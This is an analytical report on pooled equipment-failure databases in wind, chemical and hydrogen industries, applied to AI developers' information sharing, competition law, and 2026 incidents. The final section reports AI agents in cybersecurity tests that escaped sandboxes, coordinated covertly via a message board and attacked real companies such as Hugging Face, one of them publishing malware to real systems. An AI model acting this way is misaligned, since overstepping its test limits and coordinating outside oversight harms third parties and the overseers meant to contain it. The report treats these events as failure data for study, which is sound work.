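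The repair rate also depends on who pays. Major repairs were most frequent at farms aged three to six years, and Yardley and colleagues point out that the manufacturer's warranty typically ends in those years. Owners try to have persistent faults fixed while the manufacturer still has to pay, so the peak doesn't necessarily show that turbines break most often at that age.

The downtime figures are less reliable than the repair rate. The same report gives 28 days of downtime per major fault in one place and an average of 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, per repaired component in another. It also gives a loss of 3,277 megawatt-hours per major fault, but an average turbine in the pool, at about 3.9 megawatts, could produce only about 2,600 megawatt-hours in 28 days at full power.

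### What a benchmark leaves out

An owner can see from a benchmark that its gearboxes need more repairs than average, but it can't look up which gearboxes failed elsewhere or why, as OREDA's members can. OREDA's estimator also needs each site's failures and hours, not just an average repair rate, to work out how much the sites differ. SPARTA receives figures from each farm, so it could publish how much the farms differ without publishing any farm's record.

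A benchmark can also change for reasons that have little to do with the turbines. SPARTA counts a forced outage whenever a fault or alarm requires an immediate stop, and when several alarms go off together, members should count only the first. Forced outages per turbine rose from 26 in 2022–23 to 63 in 2024–25, while lost production per megawatt fell by 12%. It seems more likely that owners changed how they recorded alarms, or that many of the new outages were very short, than that turbines became more than twice as likely to fail. Yardley and colleagues don't discuss the rise.

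The electricity grid affects the availability figures too. When the network can't carry all the power, its operator tells wind farms to produce less. Seagreen, a large Scottish farm, lost over half its expected production this way, according to public data. OREDA leaves out stops with an outside cause, but SPARTA's availability measure includes this lost production, so a Scottish farm can look worse than an English one even if its turbines work just as well.

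Sharing only monthly figures reveals less about each company, but it can still reveal too much. One of the three turbine manufacturers in the pool supplied only one wind farm, so a benchmark for its turbines would be that farm's record.

SPARTA has grown, but it probably covers a smaller share of British offshore wind than it once did. SPARTA's *Portfolio Review 2016* (2017) reports coverage of 1,378 turbines and 93.7% of operating capacity, with 76 monthly figures per member, compared with 159 today. By November 2018 coverage was 77%, according to PES (2018). The latest report puts the capacity covered at over 7.5 gigawatts but gives no percentage. Britain already had over 6.6 gigawatts of offshore wind in 2018 and has built several large farms since.

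SPARTA was still running and inviting new members in January 2026. Good offshore data are still hard to find elsewhere. Cevasco, Koukoura and Kolios, in *Reliability, availability, maintainability data review for the identification of trends*, collected results from 24 wind data initiatives and still found offshore data scarce.

### Chemical plants: strict rules first

The Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) was a project of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). CCPS had been trying to start an equipment database since 1987, and by the late 1990s the effort had wide support. *Guidelines for Improving Plant Reliability through Data Collection and Analysis*, the CCPS book that defines PERD, thanks representatives of 25 companies, including Dow, DuPont, Exxon and Shell. OREDA, by comparison, has never had more than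 11 members. DNV, which has managed OREDA, drafted the book and wrote the software.

The rules were similar to OREDA's. CCPS's *Bylaws for the Process Equipment Reliability Database* (1997) gave each participant one seat on a steering committee and set an annual fee, plus an extra fee for anyone who joined after January 1998. But the committee had less power than OREDA's. CCPS's director appointed its chair, could overrule its decisions and could close the database if it had too little data or money.

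In 1998 each contributor had to supply a minimum amount of operating experience, for example 8 years on compressors, 50 on heat exchangers or 100 on relief valves, which release gas or liquid when the pressure gets too high. Years could be added up across items, so eight compressors followed for one year would be enough. In return, the contributor would get everybody's raw data with the names removed. Companies with no equipment of their own could pay CCPS to search the data for them.

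The minimum was a small amount of data (Total alone gave OREDA roughly 56 compressor-years in phase XII), but it could still have produced useful results. If 20 companies had each supplied 100 years of experience with relief valves, and the valves had failed as rarely as Rausand's gate valve, the pool would have gained records of about 21 failures in the first year.

CCPS also tried to fix problems that OREDA still has:

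- At least three companies had to contribute data on a type of equipment before CCPS would share it.
- Staff would enter facts, and the software would work out the failure mode. If a relief valve set to open at 10 bar opened at 12, the software would record that it opened above its set pressure. At 15 bar or more, it would record a failure to open.
- Each company would state which failure modes its records covered, and from what date. If a company had never recorded leaks, its operating hours would not make everyone's leak rate look too low.

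The software rule assigns the same failure mode whenever two engineers enter the same pressures, so it could have prevented much of the miscoding that Sandtorv and colleagues found in OREDA's quality checks.

Before a company could submit any data, CCPS required it to qualify as a certified subscriber:

1. The company writes a plan for how it will collect and check its data, and CCPS approves it.
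2. CCPS reviews the procedures for converting the company's maintenance records into PERD's format.
3. An inspector visits the site and looks at the records.
4. The company corrects any problems the inspector finds.

The company would then have to requalify every three years. It would check each batch of data before the administrator checked it again, and an outside auditor would examine the whole process about every two years. A site that kept making mistakes would pay for the extra supervision.

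CCPS held old records to the same standard. It accepted that this might rule out large amounts of existing data, but said it worried more about filling the database with unreliable records.

### How much data PERD gathered

PERD seems to have gathered little data, although CCPS's pages on the project give no number of records. In April 2001, four years after the bylaws, the project was still testing its software. Reynolds and Thomas (2001), in *Predicting Relief Valve Reliability*, expected "a large amount of data" within several months. Thomas, who chaired the project, was more cautious in a paper with Moosemiller the same month, *Establishing a Data Farm to Harvest Quality Information* (2001), which acknowledged that putting quality first delayed the start and initially reduced the amount of data.

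PERD did receive some data. *Semi-Automated Work Process for Capturing Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2010) describes how Chevron and Air Products sent it their relief valve test data through the workshop that tested the valves. The workshop's technicians already recorded the pressure at which each valve opened, and the workshop had made its software compatible with PERD's. The paper appeared nine years after Reynolds and Thomas expected the large amount of data. Thomas worked for Air Products when the project started.

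CCPS later asked companies for much less. AIChE's *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD)* invites them to send a spreadsheet of data on any equipment they like, from which PERD would calculate failure rates where it had enough data. That page, last updated in December 2016, also lists the project as complete and closed to volunteers. Yet AIChE's *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) WebEx* (2017) invited companies to learn about new PERD software in October 2017. CCPS may have ended the development project while still hoping to collect data, but there is little sign that the pool is active in 2026.

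According to the 1998 book, CCPS was expected to eventually publish the database for the general public. Instead, CCPS put definitions on sale. AIChE's *Taxonomy* offers the classifications for plants, process units, instrument loops, piping and relief valves at $50 each. Like ISO 14224, these specify how a company should record a failure. But OREDA's members also had a database of failures to offer newcomers, while PERD's members apparently had little failure data.

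The certification rules are the most likely reason. A company had to pay its fee, write a plan and adapt its software before it could submit a record or see anyone else's. Its past records were probably of little use. The first companies to finish would also have found an almost empty database, so each had a reason to wait for the others.

Companies could also get some of the benefit from an American Petroleum Institute project on how often to inspect equipment, which had the same contractor and many of the same companies. Its relief valve method used public data and some data from its committee. A company that mainly wanted to inspect its valves less often could use this method without being certified by PERD. Reynolds and Thomas, reporting on their own work, credit the project with savings of over $100 million.

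### Hydrogen: not enough hours

Many hydrogen plants are new, so even a company with perfect records would have little to contribute. *Towards a reliability database for hydrogen equipment* (Kråkenes, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, reviewed the existing data collections and found none good enough for calculating failure rates. Three of the four researchers work at SINTEF, the institute that once managed OREDA.

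| Collection | Who contributes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Hydrogen Safety's member tool | Members that report failures at refuelling stations | Failure rates for hydrogen components |
| Composite data from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) | 44 American refuelling stations, as of 2020 | Anonymised maintenance figures, published twice a year |
| SAFEN joint industry project | Companies working on hydrogen, ammonia and carbon storage | Shared experience; so far, a specification for a database of leaks |

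The Center for Hydrogen Safety, also part of AIChE, has a reciprocity rule like OREDA's, under which members report failures in exchange for failure rates. Kråkenes and colleagues thought NREL's collection was perhaps the best organised, but it doesn't define failure modes well enough, so two stations may record the same fault differently.

Two public databases, with over 220 and over 700 events, describe hydrogen accidents and near misses. They can help an engineer recognise what might go wrong, but they can't provide a failure rate because they don't record exposure.

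Kråkenes and colleagues also blame a lack of incentives. No regulation requires companies to share data, and no major hydrogen accident has pushed the industry to cooperate, as accidents did in oil and gas.

### Borrowing a rate from another industry

Hydrogen analysts therefore often take failure rates from OREDA and adjust them using expert judgement. Kråkenes and colleagues give the example of an adsorber, a vessel filled with material that traps impurities and lets hydrogen through. OREDA's taxonomy includes adsorbers, but no member has supplied failure data on them, so the paper uses OREDA's rate for vessels in general, 91 critical failures per million hours.

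Most of those failures have little to do with the vessel itself. Wrong instrument readings account for 46 of the 91, abnormal process measurements for 24, and leaks for only 7. One is recorded as "fail to start on demand", which does not apply to a vessel. The borrowed rate probably reflects the instruments on oil and gas vessels more than the ways adsorbers fail.

An adsorber also differs from an ordinary vessel in that its pressure rises and falls repeatedly as it traps impurities and is then cleaned. If one of its valves moved every ten minutes, it would move over 52,000 times a year, while a shut-off valve that moves once a month would move 12 times. If each movement causes wear, the shut-off valve's hourly failure rate would badly underestimate how often the adsorber valve fails, so an analyst would need a failure rate per movement.

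Here too, a failure rate depends on which parts it covers. An earlier study that Kråkenes and colleagues discuss estimated the failure rate of an adsorber unit from its valves and left out the vessels. OREDA's vessel figures leave out the main valves, so an analyst needs both the valve and vessel figures and can add them without double counting.

Kråkenes and colleagues don't estimate how wrong the borrowed rates are, and nobody could without hydrogen data to compare them with. Suppose a hydrogen vessel really leaks four times as often as the borrowed rate, or 28 times per million hours instead of 7. A station with one vessel would expect a leak about once in 4 years instead of once in 16. After a year without a leak, its owner would have almost no evidence about which rate was right. If 44 stations with one vessel each pooled a year of records, they would expect about 11 leaks instead of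 3, probably enough to notice the error.

As with any prior, the weight given to the borrowed rate matters. Suppose the pool has 11 leaks in 385,000 hours:

- If the borrowed rate counts as 1 leak in 143,000 hours, the updated rate is about 23 per million hours, fairly close to the true 28.
- If it counts as 7 leaks in a million hours, the updated rate is only 13.

An analyst who trusts the oil and gas data because there is so much of it will therefore correct the error more slowly. Underestimating the leak rate can lead a designer to put a station too close to other buildings, while overestimating it can make the station needlessly expensive.

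Kråkenes and colleagues propose a new hydrogen database, HYREDA, based on OREDA. They argue against adding hydrogen to OREDA itself because its members already struggle to supply enough recent data and have little reason to collect hydrogen data. OREDA has recently sought data on lower-carbon equipment, which suggests more interest in hydrogen than they describe, but hydrogen companies would still have to supply most of the records.

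### Why some pools filled and others did not

Confidentiality doesn't explain why SPARTA gathered far more data than PERD seems to have. Both removed contributors' names, and PERD's rule that three companies must contribute protected its contributors more than OREDA's published conditions do.

The pools differ more clearly in when they started collecting data. OREDA's founders started with records they already had and wrote their guideline afterwards. SPARTA had data within about a year of starting and has since doubled the number of figures it collects. PERD's sponsors insisted on good records from the start, so for years they had rules and no data. OREDA's approach allowed miscoded records in, but companies could use the data while they improved it.

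SPARTA's members also receive benchmarks every month, which an owner can use at its next maintenance meeting, while a PERD member would have had to wait until enough other companies had finished certification. SPARTA's members also mostly want to know the same things because they all run offshore turbines in British waters. PERD's sponsors included oil refiners, plastics makers, industrial gas suppliers and insurers, so it was less likely that several would want to share data on the same equipment at the same time. Kråkenes and colleagues give the similarity of OREDA's members as a possible reason for its success.

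Three industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. SPARTA was easier to fill partly because members had to submit less data, and they can't use it to look up why a gearbox failed. If companies had contributed enough data to PERD, it would have been the better source for a risk analyst.

PERD's relief valve tests suggest how a pool might get detailed records with less extra work. Plants have to test these valves anyway, and the workshop recorded the results as part of the test. HYREDA could likewise start with a few kinds of equipment that stations already have to inspect. Kråkenes and colleagues want it to begin with fewer data fields than OREDA, which requires some fields in every record and expects others in at least 85% of records. Each extra field would give analysts more detail but also give small hydrogen companies another reason not to join.

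## What AI developers share now and what competition law allows

Unlike hydrogen companies, the largest AI developers have enough operating hours to pool, because their systems run all day. But they keep no common record of those hours or of their failures. They mostly exchange warnings, and some say competition law stops them from exchanging more.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

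- Vulnerabilities are ways to get past a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

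It is less clear how information passes from one company to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an exchange between teams that work on the same risks at different companies. Companies may use what they receive only for purposes on a fixed list, such as testing their models, detecting misuse or planning for incidents. The Forum has not explained in its updates whether its staff remove the sender's name, as OREDA's project manager does.

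Members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but doesn't give the number of items members exchanged or the number each company sent. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses.

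Outsiders can check very little of this. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so they can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director described the agreement to Congress as a voluntary side agreement. If a member can read the others' warnings without sending any, the Forum has the free-rider problem that OREDA's reciprocity rule addresses. The problem is probably milder for warnings than for failure data, because a company that tells its rivals about a criminal group attacking AI models reveals little about itself and may benefit if they shut the group out too.

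None of the three categories includes a count of failures or exposure. A member that sends 40 jailbreaks may only have searched harder than one that sends 5.

Meserole also advised Congress that sharing channels should favour useful information over volume. This makes sense for warnings, because a security team can't read everything. But calculating a failure rate also requires records of equipment that didn't fail, such as the subsea control modules in Selvik and Ford's data that never failed.

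The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal reports to a regulator do, but its own agreement has no category for them. If an AI system broke out of its test environment and did no harm, a member might describe this as a vulnerability or a capability of concern. Those categories fit outside attacks and dangerous abilities better than mishaps in a company's own work, though.

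The biggest known change in how members use the agreement concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The Forum also planned in February to try sharing with developers outside its membership, but by September 2026 the news list on its website included no such trial. In the summer of 2026 its members included neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up.

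### Other channels

Developers also publish some cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), part of an index of developers' safety practices, lists at least eight OpenAI reports, from February 2024 to October 2025, on people who had used its models for purposes such as phishing and influence campaigns. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from them without knowing how many accounts it checked.

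Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect events that journalists and others have already made public. They therefore record incidents but not how much the systems involved were used, like the two public databases of hydrogen accidents.

American companies share cybersecurity warnings through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. The White House proposed one for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates work on security flaws that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The clearinghouse should produce useful warnings about faulty software, but it won't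 show how often AI systems themselves fail.

Two more commitments followed in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and suggested organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the evaluators' access as ongoing and "employee-like", covering internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed it. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced by early December that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

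Of all these channels, embedded evaluators come closest to providing the data needed to calculate a failure rate. With an employee's access they could count runs as well as failures, and an organisation that worked at several companies could use the same definitions in each. But the companies have promised access, not a count, and evaluators will probably have to keep much of what they learn confidential. For now the arrangement can produce findings about one company at a time.

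The other commitment is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #188*, it gave developers permission to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to set up embedded evaluators. Common standards could provide the definitions for a future database but would not supply its data, as PERD's sponsors found when they spent years on rules for chemical plant data.

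### How exchanging data can break competition law

Rivals that know enough about each other can stop competing without making a deal. Suppose developer A learns that B won't release its next model before spring. A can then delay its own model, keep its prices up and spend less, and B can do the same if it has similar information about A. Information about prices, output and future plans is therefore the riskiest to exchange. The repair history of a gas compressor is much safer to share, because it describes the past and is little help in setting prices.

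In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement on prices or output as illegal in itself. They usually judge an exchange of information by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

Sending data through an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), the plaintiff accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of holding down salaries by exchanging pay data, which a consultant analysed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, partly because the data were recent and specific and employees couldn't see them. A neutral manager like OREDA's would therefore protect a shared AI failure database only if it controlled what the members received.

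Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, even a single exchange of future prices or product plans can break the law, whether the companies share the information directly or through a third party. Old data, public data and totals that don't reveal individual companies' figures raise less concern. The Commission also suggests giving sensitive figures to a trustee, or to a "clean team" that has no part in commercial decisions.

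Cooperation on safety can also break competition law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce exhaust emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An AI pool could break the law in a similar way if its members agreed that nobody had to beat the average failure rate.

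### Safe harbours that American agencies have withdrawn

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which an agency will normally not challenge a company's conduct. The best known one for shared data came from a 1996 statement on health care by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which companies in other industries also used as a guide. It had four main conditions:

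1. A third party collected the data.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five companies contributed to each published figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
4. Nobody could identify a company's data from the published figures.

The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July.

AI developers might have struggled to meet these conditions anyway. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so nearly all of them would have had to contribute to every figure. If five contributed and one had twice as many runs as each of the others, its share would be a third, over the limit.

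In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These had a safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* asks the agencies to restore. The leading AI developers' combined share would almost certainly be well over 20%, so the withdrawal matters to them mainly because lawyers no longer have a general account of how the agencies judge collaborations.

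One relevant document remains, a 2014 statement that competition law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, the statement focuses on technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses and does not adequately cover much of what the Forum shares. The statement supports exchanging warnings but doesn't clearly cover sharing how many training runs a company has done.

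In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidance, including on data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute replied that a safe harbour for AI should cover security and also safety problems such as hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. In September the Justice Department was still considering guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

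### A research law and a proposed exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection. It has covered joint research since 1984 and joint production since 1993. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture are liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of the triple damages that competition law normally allows. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits. The Act can cover the exchange and analysis of research information, but not the exchange of data on prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

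Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act rarely helps with AI security because researchers need to warn each other quickly, and a formal contract often doesn't suit that. The article also describes business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it is likely to challenge a plan, as too slow because they often take months.

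Both objections are much weaker for a failure database, which would run for years under a written contract, as OREDA did through its first 14 phases. The new database's founders could notify the government when they signed the contract, and could wait several months for a letter while they agreed on definitions.

A bill that senators introduced in July 2026 would go further. Under Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies could exchange information about six kinds of serious AI risk without breaking competition law. These include theft of a model by a hostile country, help with weapons, and any substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system. The exemption has several limits:

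- The exchange must be in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of it may serve another purpose.
- A company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it met these conditions.
- The recipient needs internal controls that limit other uses of the information.
- Exchanging prices or costs gets no protection.

Records of AI systems escaping from their test environments would fit well within the bill's scope. Exposure figures, such as run counts, would probably qualify too, since nobody can evaluate a risk properly without them, but a company might have trouble proving that a rival's figures had no other use. A database of everyday failures, such as hallucinations, would mostly fall outside the bill.

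In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relayed a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the proposal doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

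### What the numbers would give away

In Mondaq's analysis, sharing incident reports is close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, while sharing training investment and release dates is closer to exchanging competitively sensitive information. A failure database needs both kinds of information, because it has to record exposure (how much the systems are used) as well as failures.

Suppose three developers report how often an AI system escaped from a test environment, and the pool publishes a total of 11 for the quarter. Developer A had 2, so it learns that B and C had 9 between them. That figure may embarrass B and C, especially as some developers were preparing to go public in 2026, but it doesn't help A set a price or time a release.

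A could try to estimate activity from failures. If its own systems escape once in 100,000 runs and it assumes the same rate for B and C, 9 escapes suggest about 900,000 runs. But with so few escapes, the 90% range from chance alone is about 470,000 to 1.6 million runs. B and C may also have quite different failure rates, so A would learn very little.

Training runs are more revealing. Suppose the same pool publishes the number of large training runs each month:

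| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| A's own | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C, by subtraction | 8 | 8 | 17 |

By March A can see that B or C, or both, have sharply increased their training. That may mean a new model is coming, and A knows this before any customer does. A could then bring its own release forward or cut its prices before the new model arrives. That might even help competition, but in a quiet month A could conclude from the same figures that it had no need to hurry. Sharing the figures three months late would help only if the new model were already out by then.

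The damage from sharing exposure data depends on which data the pool needs. Calculating how often systems escape during tests requires the number of test runs, which shows how much testing a company does and perhaps that a release is close. Calculating how often they fail in customers' hands requires the number of customer runs, which shows the size and growth of the business. Oil companies rarely face this problem, since the hours a compressor ran reveal little about a company's plans.

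Developers could also report the number of runs as a range. If a company states only that it had between one million and two million runs, this adds an error of at most a factor of two to the estimated failure rate. That error matters little when the company has seen only two failures, because two failures already leave an eighteenfold uncertainty in the rate, but it matters more once the pool has twenty failures.

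Besides competition law, a company may withhold such numbers because it regards them as trade secrets. But developers sometimes publish revealing figures. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI showed in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models had improved over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better, so rivals can use the figures to gauge OpenAI's progress in training. OpenAI called on other developers to publish theirs too.

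Publishing figures to everyone is usually legally safer than sharing them only with rivals, because customers and newcomers see them too. OpenAI suggested using perplexity to pace AI development. But if competitors agreed to slow down when perplexity reached a certain level, they would be limiting output, even if the figures were public.

### Obstacle or excuse

People who consider the law a real obstacle point to what developers have avoided discussing. Just Security's article quotes Meserole's testimony that Forum members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to identifying distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. It also reports that developers' staff often blame company lawyers for the lack of cooperation. Its authors helped shape the July bill and support it, so they have an interest in the question, but Meserole's account of his own members is harder to dismiss.

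Sceptics of an antitrust exemption for AI developers include competition officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the combination would protect established companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

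OpenAI's conduct also supports the sceptics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Even Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once the legal risk was gone, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

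The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ferguson was alarmed by the companies' request for permission to slow AI development together, which could amount to an agreement to limit output. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described the companies as seeking a broad exemption for that purpose. Pooling failure records involves no such agreement, and several of the sceptics accept this kind of technical sharing.

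Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate, because a statement from a federal agency doesn't stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing. Contributing to a failure database would bring a developer no immediate revenue, while losing a lawsuit could cost it three times the damage it caused. A cautious lawyer may therefore refuse even if the company would probably win.

Developers could narrow this uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that any leading AI developer with a concern would get a meeting. Several developers could jointly ask the department for a business review letter, listing the exact figures they wanted to pool and how old and how aggregated each would be. The reply would show which exposure figures, if any, the department objected to.

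## The AI agent incidents of 2026 read as failure records

In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the public internet while developers and a government institute were training or testing them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Each attempt at a task is called a run. The published accounts of these incidents show how much of an OREDA-style record AI developers could already fill in.

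### The cases side by side

Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The target usually sits in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The tester switches off some of the filters that normally block misuse, to find out what the model can do.

OpenAI described the largest case in a technical report in August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the same case in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three break-ins, and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers one of the institute's own tests. OpenAI (2026) added a case from tests run by Irregular, an outside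 contractor. Meta and Google have published less. Meta's statement appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and the software developer Willison (2026) uses his blog to quote press reports of Google's confirmation.

| Tester and models | What the agents did | Worst effect | Cause given | Who noticed | Exposure published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories | Unknown flaws in shared software | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | "Tens of thousands" of agents |
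| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Broke into three organisations | Reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | 141,006 runs |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 actions outside the test, some aimed at real people | No harm found | Internet open on purpose; hard or faulty tasks | AISI's security monitoring | 122 runs |
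| Irregular: OpenAI models | Broke into a real website that shared a name with the practice target | None found beyond the site's own data | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular | None |
| Irregular: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Accounts differ | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular | None |
| Irregular: Google's Gemini | Broke into three companies | None, according to Google | Not given in detail | Not given | None |

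Dates, models and causes are mostly available, so those fields would be fairly easy to fill in a shared database. Deciding what failed would be harder, because AI records would need a boundary between the model and the sandbox, like the one OREDA draws between a compressor and its turbine.

Anthropic's sandbox had an open internet connection, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic therefore considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. AISI's sandbox worked, but the agents misused internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, so the failure lay mainly with the agents. At OpenAI, both the sandbox and the agents failed. A developer that had to record an incident under one heading would have a reason to choose the sandbox, especially if it belonged to a contractor. A shared database could avoid this by keeping a separate record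 for each item that failed and linking the records.

OREDA's severity classes don't fit well either, because they grade how far an item has lost its function, and these agents kept working on their tasks, some of them for days. Developers pooling their records would first have to define staying within the test's limits as part of the agent's function, and then grade how far the agent strayed from those limits.

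A shared database could usefully grade each incident by what the agent did once it had evidence that its target was real. Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 considered early in its run that the target might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's newer internal model stopped, and Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases.

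The detection field would record the open internet connection in Irregular's tests as a hidden fault, like the one in Rausand's gate valve. Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April, but it found them only when it searched its old runs on 23 and 24 July. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

### One attack or 700 failures

On 8 July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack.

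This is 1 attack, 700 failed agents, 1,200 failed agents or 17,600 failures, depending on the unit. By OREDA's logic the count would be 700 or 1,200, because two compressors that break down from the same bad fuel are two failures.

A count of 700 failures would badly mislead anyone who put it into a standard formula, because the formula assumes that failures are independent and these were not. It would give a 95% interval of about 650 to 750, which implies that the rate is known to within 8%. But the agents divided up the work, and one of them acted as a coordinator and assigned tasks to the others. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found 9 that had received assignments traceable to that agent. If the first few agents had not found each other, there might have been no attack at all.

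Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several items at once. Counted as a single event, the attack gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period like the one observed. The estimate is imprecise, but it reflects how little data there is.

Which count is right depends on the question. To estimate how often a developer will have such an attack, an analyst needs the number of attacks and the number of large tests. To estimate how an attack grows, the agents matter, and METR's figures supply two branches of an event tree:

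1. An agent that OpenAI launched found the message board. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, the probability was between 1% and 6%.
2. An agent that used the board joined the attack. The probability was about 700 in 1,200, or 58%.

OpenAI could remove the uncertainty in the first branch, because it knows how many agents it launched. It withheld some quantitative details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. The figure in the second branch is more worrying, and it suggests that keeping agents apart would prevent far more harm than getting a few more of them to decline.

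A pool could record the attack as one event and list how many agents were launched, how many were in contact and how many were involved. An analyst could then use whichever count suited the question.

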